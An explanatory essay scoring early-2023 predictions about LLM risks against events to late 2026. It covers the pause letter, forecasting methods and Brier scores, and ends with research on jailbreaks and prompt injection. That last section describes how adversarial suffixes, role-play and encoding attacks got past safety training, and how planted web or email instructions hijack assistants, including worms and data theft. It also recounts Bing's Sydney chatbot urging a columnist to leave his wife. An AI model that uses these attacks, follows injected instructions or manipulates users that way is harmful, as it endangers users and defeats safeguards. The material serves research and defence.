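# Early 2023 predictions about the risks of large language models, scored against events up to December 2026

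## What was predicted in early 2023, and who was predicting

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained to predict text. It can answer questions, write, program and operate other software. Researchers had studied LLMs for several years before the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, an LLM-based chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Over the following months, researchers, company leaders, economists, police agencies and campaigners made many public predictions about how LLMs would affect security, public information, work and the pace of AI development. Most date from January to July 2023, and by December 2026 many could be checked against events.

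### The systems people were reacting to

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it computes a probability for every token that might come next at each point in an enormous body of text. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. To write, the trained model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, which is partly why LLMs hallucinate (present false statements as fact).

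A raw text predictor makes a poor assistant, so OpenAI added a second stage of training. According to OpenAI (2022), published at ChatGPT's launch, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several candidate replies by quality. A separate "reward model" learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI tuned the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that this stage of training had no source of truth, and that a model trained to be more cautious would decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT could fail a question in one wording and get it right in another, and it sometimes complied with harmful requests.

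ChatGPT was not a great technical leap. Its underlying model had finished training in early 2022, and a critical essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, judged it not particularly more powerful than its predecessors. But more than a million people tried it within days, and Murray (2023) put the number of users at over 100 million by January. The first wave of alarm therefore followed wider access to LLMs more than new capabilities. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) had already reported in late January that the chatbot stumbled over common sense, paradoxes and ambiguity.

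On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chat mode, running on a newer OpenAI model that the company described as more powerful than ChatGPT. Microsoft meant it for tasks such as planning trips, comparing televisions and summarising financial reports. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent two hours talking to it. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described how the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It also listed things it said it would like to do, including hacking computers and spreading misinformation.

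Roose had steered the chatbot there with questions about the "shadow self" of Jungian psychology, and he pointed out that it could only write about such acts, not carry them out. The episode was good evidence that Microsoft had weak control over its product in long conversations, but much weaker evidence about what an LLM might do in the world. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, attributed the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to mirror the user's tone. Microsoft responded by capping chats at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, which it announced in a second post under the same title.

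OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and most of that year's arguments about what language models could do began with this model. The figures below come from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US bar exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
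| Short Python programming tasks (HumanEval) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Hard programming puzzles (LeetCode) | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 8th–22nd percentile | 8th–22nd percentile |

GPT-4 did well on exams that rewarded wide knowledge and fluent short answers, but badly on problems that needed a long chain of correct steps. It had little information about events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience. It could give wrong answers confidently without checking its work, and its code could contain security flaws.

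Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, try to make it misbehave. An early version gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical, but the released version refused the same request. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Users could still write inputs, called jailbreaks, that got the model to give help it was trained to refuse.

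The same report also contains a forecast. OpenAI wanted to know how good GPT-4 would be before paying to train it, so its researchers trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to the small models, and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. It fixed the prediction shortly after the training run began, and the prediction was highly accurate. Its predictions of GPT-4's performance were also close on most of a set of programming problems, after it left out the 15 hardest.

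Other abilities did not follow a smooth curve. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. So in March 2023 a developer could forecast quite precisely how well its next model would predict text, but knew much less about which skills the model would gain. The harm or benefit from those skills was even harder to forecast, and the curve gave no information about it.

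### The pause letter and the replies to it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, framed the public argument. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March and reached the press around 29 March, two weeks after GPT-4's release. It called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, legal liability for harm, and watermarks to distinguish synthetic content from real. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including Elon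 Musk's.

Its best-known passage consists of four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? And should they risk losing control of civilisation?

These are questions about what people ought to allow, so events cannot settle them. They are best read as warnings, which are claims that something could happen, made to prompt action and without a stated probability. A forecast has a date or a probability that lets someone check it later. Still, each question contains a factual expectation, such as that propaganda will multiply or that machines will take over most work, and both supporters and critics argued about those expectations as if the institute had forecast them. Not every signatory shared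 all of them. Some signed because companies seemed to be releasing systems faster than anyone could test them, though they did not expect a pause and were not thinking mainly of extinction.

Some critics objected to the letter's wording. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell quoted in WGBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), liked the idea of a pause but called the letter vague. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

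Mitchell had a particular reason to object, because the institute had supported its case by citing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper she wrote with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. The title refers to systems that string words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. The four replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. The statement traces the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. The longer passage reprinted in Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* names three of those harms: exploited workers and mass data theft, an explosion of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", which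 they thought drew attention away from companies' present conduct.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, addressed the open letter's questions one at a time in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were among the main risks of AI, but disagreed with the letter about how the harm would happen.

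They argued that the hard part of propaganda had always been distributing false content, not writing it. Models good enough to write it had been openly available for some time, and the two knew of no prominent campaign that had used them. They worried more about people trusting a chatbot when accuracy mattered. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

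On jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a model's bar exam score revealed much about its usefulness in a law office. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, citing artists whose work image generators had used without payment and workers paid under $2 an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT. They emphasized ordinary security holes rather than runaway machines. Users had already coaxed confidential details out of nearly every chatbot released, and even with the models already on sale, an assistant connected to someone's accounts might leak personal data, shut down systems or pass a self-spreading attack to other assistants.

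They also thought a pause would not work. A 4-gigabyte model derived from Meta's LLaMA, roughly comparable to GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air, and nobody could recall such a model once people had copied it. They argued that new abilities and risks would come mainly from the thousands of applications developers were building around LLMs, and much less from model size.

These replies also contain predictions, though they have sometimes been read as simple scepticism. Narayanan and Kapoor had views about where misinformation would come from, what employers would do and how attackers would get in. The two camps agreed on many of the harms to expect but disagreed about how they would happen. This makes the predictions harder to score, because someone can be right that a harm is coming but wrong about how it comes about.

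The last and shortest of the agenda-setting documents appeared on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading laboratories among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

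The statement gives no date, no probability and no account of how extinction might happen. This probably helped so many people to sign it, but it leaves very little to check. Critics asked why executives would warn the world about products they were still building. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

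### The forecasters, by how they reasoned

Alongside the open letters, people made a larger number of narrower claims. Sorting these people by method is more useful than sorting them by job title, since two professors of computer science might reach their views in entirely different ways.

- Company leaders reasoned from what they saw in their own laboratories and planned to build next, which gave them knowledge that outsiders lacked and also a product to promote.
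- Some machine-learning researchers used trend extrapolation: they measured how fast test scores, computing power and running speed had been rising and carried the lines forward.
- Security researchers attacked the models of the day and argued that any weakness they found would matter more once companies connected those models to email, browsers and payment systems.
- Economists split occupations into tasks and estimated task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a model could speed up or perform, which measures what is possible and not how many jobs will go.
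- Critics of AI claims started from harms already on record and asked what stood between an impressive demonstration and an effect on ordinary life.
- Tournament forecasters put numerical probabilities on precisely worded questions, and the ones with a proven record of accuracy, usually on politics and economics, go by the name of superforecasters.

The groups overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor argued as critics when they wrote about propaganda and as security researchers when they wrote about personal assistants. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, and the company had already published the fitted curve for GPT-4, a direct example of trend extrapolation.

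### Why late 2026 is a good time to look back

Three-year forecasts were common in 2023, and several made late that year have now reached their deadlines. In November 2023 Musk said that AI that could write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, or discover new physics, was less than three years away. The same month Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had cut their estimate of the time until a weak form of general AI from 20 years to 3. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jai Bhavnani expected that within three years AI would find ways to exploit at least 90% of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move digital money.

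Other claims from 2023 run to 2028, 2030 or beyond, and most of them can't be settled yet. The claims that can be scored now come disproportionately from people who expected rapid change, because they tended to name near dates. People who thought general AI was decades or centuries away seldom predicted anything that could be checked by the end of 2026.

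## How to score a past claim about AI

People often disagree about old predictions because they disagree about what the words meant. A fair score depends heavily on deciding, before looking at the evidence, what the person claimed, by what date it would happen, and what would have counted as being wrong.

### Fixing the claim

The scorer first records the claim's exact wording and date, because a paraphrase can change its meaning. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute described the same request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". A small model with better training can outperform a large one, so a laboratory could comply with one version and still violate the other. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published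 dated predictions on 1 January 2018, avoids this problem by never editing them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explained that he adds comments to copies of his tables and doesn't correct even the typos in the original post.

The claim also has to be the speaker's own forecast. Jessica Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions*, a list posted on the forum LessWrong, sorts statements by the date they fall due. Some of the people on it only quoted other people's estimates, as Tegmark did with Metaculus, and Taylor cautioned that quoting an estimate may not mean agreeing with it.

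Next, the scorer separates forecasts from warnings. Events can show whether a forecast was right, but a warning may be right even if the harm never happens. The scorer therefore judges a warning by whether the danger was real, and does not assign it a probability that the speaker never gave.

The scorer next needs a resolution criterion, an observable fact that settles whether the claim was right. If the speaker didn't give one, the scorer has to write one that the speaker would have accepted at the time. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher on Taylor's list, included one in his prediction. He gave a 50% chance that a language model of 2030 could prove more of five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and do so faster. It is hard to think of an observation that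 would settle a pseudonymous user's prediction that the hard problem of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) would "hit us like a train" within 3 to 12 months.

Joint statements are hard to score. The Future of Life Institute said that its answers about the pause letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so a clarification from the institute does not establish what the signatories meant. A scorer can at best look for a criterion that both a typical signatory and an informed critic would have agreed to in March 2023.

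### Four steps from ability to harm

Two people can seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it spreads into products and when it measurably affects society. In the study's example, a researcher who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

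Claims about harm need to be divided slightly more finely, because a dangerous ability matters little if the people who would misuse it can't access it or don't bother to use it.

- **Ability:** a model can do the task.
- **Access:** the relevant people can get a model to do it for them, through an ordinary product, a jailbreak or a downloaded copy.
- **Use:** they actually do so.
- **Effect:** the use changes something measurable, such as money stolen, votes cast or people employed.

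Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and success at one step is only weak evidence of success at the next. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software can spread almost instantly.

It can be hard to establish even whether AI is able to do a task. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked machine-learning researchers' 2016 predictions about 32 narrow tasks. The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. The researchers had put a 90% chance on AI beating people at the video game Angry Birds by early 2023. No laboratory had announced such a result, probably because none had seriously tried. Levermore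 could count only what laboratories had disclosed, and so marked the task as unmet.

### Evidence and verdicts

After fixing the criterion and the step, the scorer looks for evidence, preferably from people with no stake in the answer, and gives one of five verdicts.

- **Held up:** events met the criterion by the deadline.
- **Held up in part:** the claim was right in direction but missed a condition, for instance because the event was smaller than predicted or came about in another way.
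- **Failed:** the deadline passed and events did not meet the criterion.
- **Still open:** the deadline lies ahead, or nobody has the evidence to settle the matter.
- **Too vague to score:** no criterion exists that both the author and a critic would plausibly have accepted.

A verdict of "held up in part" should always name the condition that failed, because it is the easiest verdict to abuse. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review run by investors, grades its own past forecasts: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partial hits count as half. The gap is much wider for the ten forecasts from 2025, where two hits and five partial hits give rates of 20% and 45%.

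Scorers also need a firm rule for predictions that come true late. In 2023 the same investors predicted that within a year some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this as a miss when the year ended, although it later came true. This seems right, because the date was part of the forecast. A note can record that the prediction came true after its deadline.

### A worked conversion

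One of the pause letter's four warnings is the question "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" It rests on the prediction that AI will fill people's sources of information with propaganda and falsehood unless someone intervenes.

A scorer has to decide what almost every word of it means. "Machines" presumably covers image and voice generators as well as LLMs. "Our information channels" could mean news sites, search results, social media or private messages, and some might be flooded while others are not. Propaganda has to be distinguished from untruth because it can consist of true facts, and an LLM that hallucinates a court case spreads untruth even though nobody is trying to persuade anyone. "Flood" is the hardest word. It could mean that there is far more of this material, that people keep running into it, or that it changes what they believe.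 Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own test. The letter has no deadline or thresholds, so the thresholds below and the deadline of December 2026 are a scorer's choices.

| Claim | Resolution criterion | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | On a major channel, the share of new items that are false or propagandistic at least doubled between 2022 and 2026, and machines made most of the extra items | A count of all AI-written pages, many of which may be advertising or harmless filler |
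| Reach | Machine-made falsehood and propaganda gets at least 5% of all views of news and political content on that channel | The number of items published, or one fake that millions of people saw |
| Effect | People who met this material changed their beliefs, votes or trust in accurate sources measurably more than similar people who did not | High view counts, or polls in which people say they are worried |

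Volume is a claim about use. Reach and effect are claims about consequences, reach for what people see and effect for what they think and do. Ability and access hardly need a test, because even critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor accepted them. If Narayanan and Kapoor were right that distribution is the hard part, the claim about volume could be true and the claim about reach false, and a single verdict on "the flood" would hide the difference. An effect could also occur without volume, through one well-timed fake recording.

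A signatory might reasonably reply that 1% of political views is already too much, and a critic might reasonably say that 5% is not a flood. The scorer should therefore set the threshold before looking at the evidence, then report whether a different threshold would change the verdict.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast with a probability allows a finer measure than a verdict. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

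Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

John Pressman, another person on Taylor's list, gave an 80% probability that people would stop seeing alignment as the core of the extinction risk from AI within 6 to 12 months, which Taylor dated to October 2024. Pressman expected this because alignment would be "largely solved or on track to being solved in the eyes of most parties". The penalty for this prediction is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it was false and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it was true. A prediction of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.25 either way.

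Squaring the error gives people a reason to state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

Whether Pressman's forecast was false depends on who the parties were. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers surveyed that spring generally did not think the field was on track to solve the alignment problem. Those researchers are only one party, and Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong. Laboratory executives, regulators and other computer scientists might have answered differently, and "on track" can be read in many ways.

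Researchers still disagreed in 2026, more than a year after the October 2024 deadline. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thought the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. With specialists still this divided, it is hard to believe that most parties had agreed by the deadline, so "failed" is the better verdict.

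Still, a scorer could reasonably mark the forecast "too vague to score", and it would then not count against Pressman. Vague wording gives a forecaster this protection, but Steinhardt's theorem contest does not.

### Baselines and small samples

A Brier score means little without a baseline, the score from a simple rule that anyone could have followed. Levermore gave the researchers surveyed in 2016 a score of 0.19, against 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.33 for picking probabilities at random. Levermore also made baselines by altering the researchers' own forecasts. Multiplying or dividing the predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which milestones AI would reach first.

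In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader disputed several of the judgements behind this result. One milestone required AI to beat the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. Levermore reversed that judgement and one other, and the score rose to 0.21. Counting one more milestone, a high-school essay good enough for high marks, would have raised it to 0.24. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a similar exercise, dated its own school-essay milestone to 2023. Changing three disputed judgements out of 32 would thus have removed nearly all of the researchers' lead over a constant 50%. They still beat the shifted versions, whose scores also got worse.

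Scores from smaller sets of predictions are even less reliable. In March 2023 one forecaster made a series of predictions about LLM products. Seven had resolved by December, with a Brier score of 0.1575 (lower is better). Six came true: three at 70%, two at 90% and one at 95%. The miss was a 90% forecast that every public model accepting audio would first turn it into text, which Google's Gemini model proved wrong. That miss accounts for 0.81 of the 1.1025 total before averaging. Without it, the score would have been about 0.05.

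The forecaster had also given 90% to a prediction that no leading laboratory would announce video features in a production-ready LLM. Gemini's launch video seemed to show such features, but Google admitted it had used still images and text prompts, and the forecaster ruled that it didn't count. The opposite ruling would have raised the score to 0.27, worse than giving 50% to every prediction. Even someone whose probabilities were exactly right would expect a score of about 0.135 on these seven questions. Luck alone would typically move that score by about 0.08 in either direction, so seven questions are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

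### How a fair-looking score can mislead

Two of those seven questions depended on Gemini, so they were not independent. Likewise, Musk's prediction about novels and physics and the Metaculus estimate that Tegmark quoted both depend largely on how fast general AI capabilities improve, so scoring them separately would count much of the same evidence twice. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and laboratories share social circles and incentives, which can lead them all to make the same mistake. The remedy is to group claims by the event they depend on and give each group roughly the weight of one claim.

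A forecaster can score well by answering easy questions. One March 2023 forecast gave a 95% chance that a public LLM would gain a quick lookup tool by the end of the year. The public release of Bing's chat mode, which Microsoft had announced in February, was enough to settle it. Giving a 5% chance to each of a list of unlikely events can also earn an excellent score, but always predicting that nothing changes does even better on the same list. The State of AI Report team rejects a coin flip as the benchmark for its record because most of its forecasts concern unusual events. A 50% hit rate on those could reflect real skill.

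The choice of claims matters as much as the scoring. A commenter on *2023 in AI predictions* complained that it concentrated on people who expected general AI soon and left out the many who did not. Taylor partly agreed, explaining that long timelines had seemed like the default view and that the people around Taylor who made specific, checkable statements mostly expected rapid change, "so there's a selection effect". Taylor then added sceptics, including Robin Hanson, who expected AI to take centuries to surpass people at almost all tasks. Another commenter pointed out that giving general AI less than a 1% chance by 2027 is also a forecast and could prove badly wrong.

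Including sceptics' forecasts has limited value because most of them fall due later. A tally made in 2026 will contain many bold near-term claims and few cautious long-term ones. Forecasters in general will look excitable if the bold claims fail, and the record will include few sceptics even if those claims succeed. A fairer comparison pairs each bold claim with what its critics expected by the same date.

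Hindsight is harder to remove. A scorer in December 2026 already knows roughly what happened and can unintentionally pick the criterion that gives a satisfying verdict. Building criteria only from documents of the time helps, but writing the test in advance and keeping it private works better. Taylor expected models to keep failing at certain word and letter puzzles that people find easy. When a commenter disagreed, Taylor kept seven puzzles private and predicted that the best model would probably not solve four out of eight by the end of 2024. Neither of them could pick convenient puzzles afterwards.

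### Averted harms and false alarms

A warning can also prompt the action that prevents the harm, and then seem mistaken because nothing happened. People still argue about whether this was true of the millennium bug. Programmers feared that computers storing years as two digits would misread the year 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, as much as $500 billion worldwide by one estimate, and the date passed with only minor faults. Sceptics noted that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less and also came through well. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software patches went out worldwide, so the unprepared benefited from other people's work, and that code reviews and preparedness exercises had found serious problems beforehand.

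The quiet night itself fits both accounts. Other evidence can separate them:

- **The unprotected.** If people without the safeguard suffered and people with it did not, the safeguard probably worked. If both were fine, a false alarm is more likely, unless protection spread from one group to the other, as the patches did.
- **Tests with the safeguard removed.** An engineer can set an unrepaired computer's clock forward and watch what fails. A laboratory can test a model before training it to refuse dangerous requests.
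- **Near misses.** A real danger usually leaves a trail of blocked attempts and faults that someone caught in time.
- **Timing and mechanism.** The response must have come before the harm was due, and must have acted on its cause.

Laboratories kept training more powerful models after the pause letter, so a pause cannot explain why a predicted harm did not happen. Other safeguards might. An early version of GPT-4 gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical, while the released version refused. This is good evidence that the model had the ability and that the safeguards restricted access to it, but it does not show whether anyone would have used the instructions or succeeded with them.

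Predictions can also help cause what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate, which chipmakers turned into a shared plan. Forecasts of rapid AI progress likewise attract money and talent. Such a forecast still counts as correct if it comes true, though its author may deserve less credit for foresight.

A warning held up in part if the danger was real and a safeguard stopped it. It failed if those without the safeguard came to no harm and nobody could reproduce the danger in tests. If nobody collected either kind of evidence, the warning stays open, even if no harm has been reported since.

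## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

GPT-4 refused far more forbidden requests than GPT-3.5, but users kept finding jailbreaks for it. In the first half of 2023, several groups of researchers argued that this problem would persist. Others warned about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads them follows them as if they came from its user.

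People often conflate three claims about jailbreaks and prompt injection: that the attacks will persist, that developers can't make them difficult to carry out, and that they will do serious harm. By December 2026, there was strong evidence that the attacks had persisted, mixed evidence on whether developers could make them difficult, and little evidence of serious harm.

### A proof that some prompt will work

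Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made the most general argument in April. They treated a model as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the model's probability distribution over sentences. It has an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊, and α is P₋'s share of P before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). Safety training makes α tiny, so the model's average score starts out close to +1.

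The theorem has two conditions. The ill-behaved part must keep an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two parts must also be distinguishable: in text typical of the ill-behaved part, each new sentence must favour that part over the other by more than β on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Then for any small margin ε, some prompt pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences this takes is

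(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The model starts out weighted heavily towards its well-behaved part, and each sentence of the prompt reduces that weighting. If the ill-behaved part's share is about two in a billion (log 1/α = 20), β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of 2.4 sentences. These inputs are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for real models. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

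Wolf and colleagues' proof is narrower than the claim in their abstract that a suitable prompt exists for any behaviour the model has some chance of showing. The theorem applies only where the behaviour comes from a separable part of the model that stays bad whatever the prompt, and nobody knows how to extract such parts from a real model. For experiments in a later revision, they substituted a copy of Meta's Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. They used it to make the ordinary Llama 2 chatbot misbehave after roughly three sentences of prompting, close to what the theory predicted. But they tested traits such as agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, which are very different from giving weapons advice.

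The theorem also applies only to the model itself, with its weights fixed. It doesn't show that attackers can get past a second program that screens requests and replies, or a company that bans suspicious accounts. Wolf and colleagues themselves suggested that limiting prompt length might help. Their score measures how bad a reply is, not whether it is accurate enough to help a criminal.

### Weak attacks and strong ones

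Automated attacks on safety-trained text models mostly failed in early 2023. In June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explained in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* why these failures were not reassuring. They ran two existing attack programs against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. The better program succeeded at most 8% of the time, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

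To find out which, they built a set of puzzles on an older model, GPT-2, and used brute force to confirm that each had a solution. The better program solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as much text. A program that misses most of the solutions known to exist can't be used to show that a model is safe.

Carlini and colleagues had another reason for doubt. They got toxic text every time they showed altered pictures to open models that could read images. They conjectured that an improved text attack "may be able to induce harmful output" in a safety-trained model too.

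The improved attack arrived within weeks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a program that automatically searched for a single piece of text that would make a model comply with many different forbidden requests. They developed it on small open models, including Vicuna, where it produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. They then tried the resulting text on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not see. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

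The conjecture held up, but its wording, "may be able to", made it easy to satisfy. It also deserves slightly less credit as foresight than its timing suggests, because Carlini and Nasr worked on both papers and may already have known that a stronger attack was coming.

Zou and colleagues also pointed to the history of image-recognition systems. Researchers had known for about a decade that small changes to a picture could fool these systems, and such attacks still worked everywhere. Developers almost never used the best defences, because these were slow, made the systems worse at their ordinary job and stopped only narrow kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues left open whether language models would go the same way, but they thought the precedent was a reason to look for alternatives to patching finished models.

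### Why larger models would not fix it

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other goals.

The second cause is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns many languages, formats and codes from its original training text, but its safety training covers far fewer of them. It may therefore understand a harmful request written in an unusual form but fail to refuse it.

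Wei and colleagues tested these ideas with 28 attacks on 32 forbidden requests, which they took or adapted from the developers' safety tests. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. They then tried their three strongest attacks on 317 new requests. At least one worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Every attack based on role play failed on Claude, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack worked.

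Neither cause goes away as models grow. The conflict between goals comes from how developers train a model, whatever its size. Growth can widen the gap in safety training, because a more capable model understands more kinds of requests. GPT-4 understood and sometimes answered some encoded requests that GPT-3.5 could not make sense of. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler filter would miss anything it couldn't read.

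Their claim about scale held up. The best test of it is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates leading models. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributed strong safeguards mostly to the effort and money companies had put into them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) further supports the idea of mismatched generalisation, by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

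Developers sounded more optimistic in 2023. Wei and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of Claude v1.3 as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". They also cite Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who was encouraged by GPT-4's progress on alignment and said the company was just getting started. Neither statement promised that a fix was near, and both are too vague to score as forecasts. Anthropic's could well have been true as a comparison with earlier versions, even though Wei and colleagues broke Claude on all 32 of their requests, because a model can become harder to break and still fail every time against someone who keeps trying.

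### Attacks on an innocent user

In a jailbreak, the user seeks help that the model is meant to refuse. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) showed that the user could instead be the victim. When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, the application gives the model the request and the page as one stretch of text. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. Greshake and colleagues compared this to a computer that runs any program it comes across.

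Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat mode and on test applications, and described the harms that might follow. An attacker could steal personal data, steer people to fraudulent sites or distort a summary. An email assistant could spread a "worm", a message that makes the assistant send the same hidden instructions to other people. Greshake and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models acted more independently and with less human oversight.

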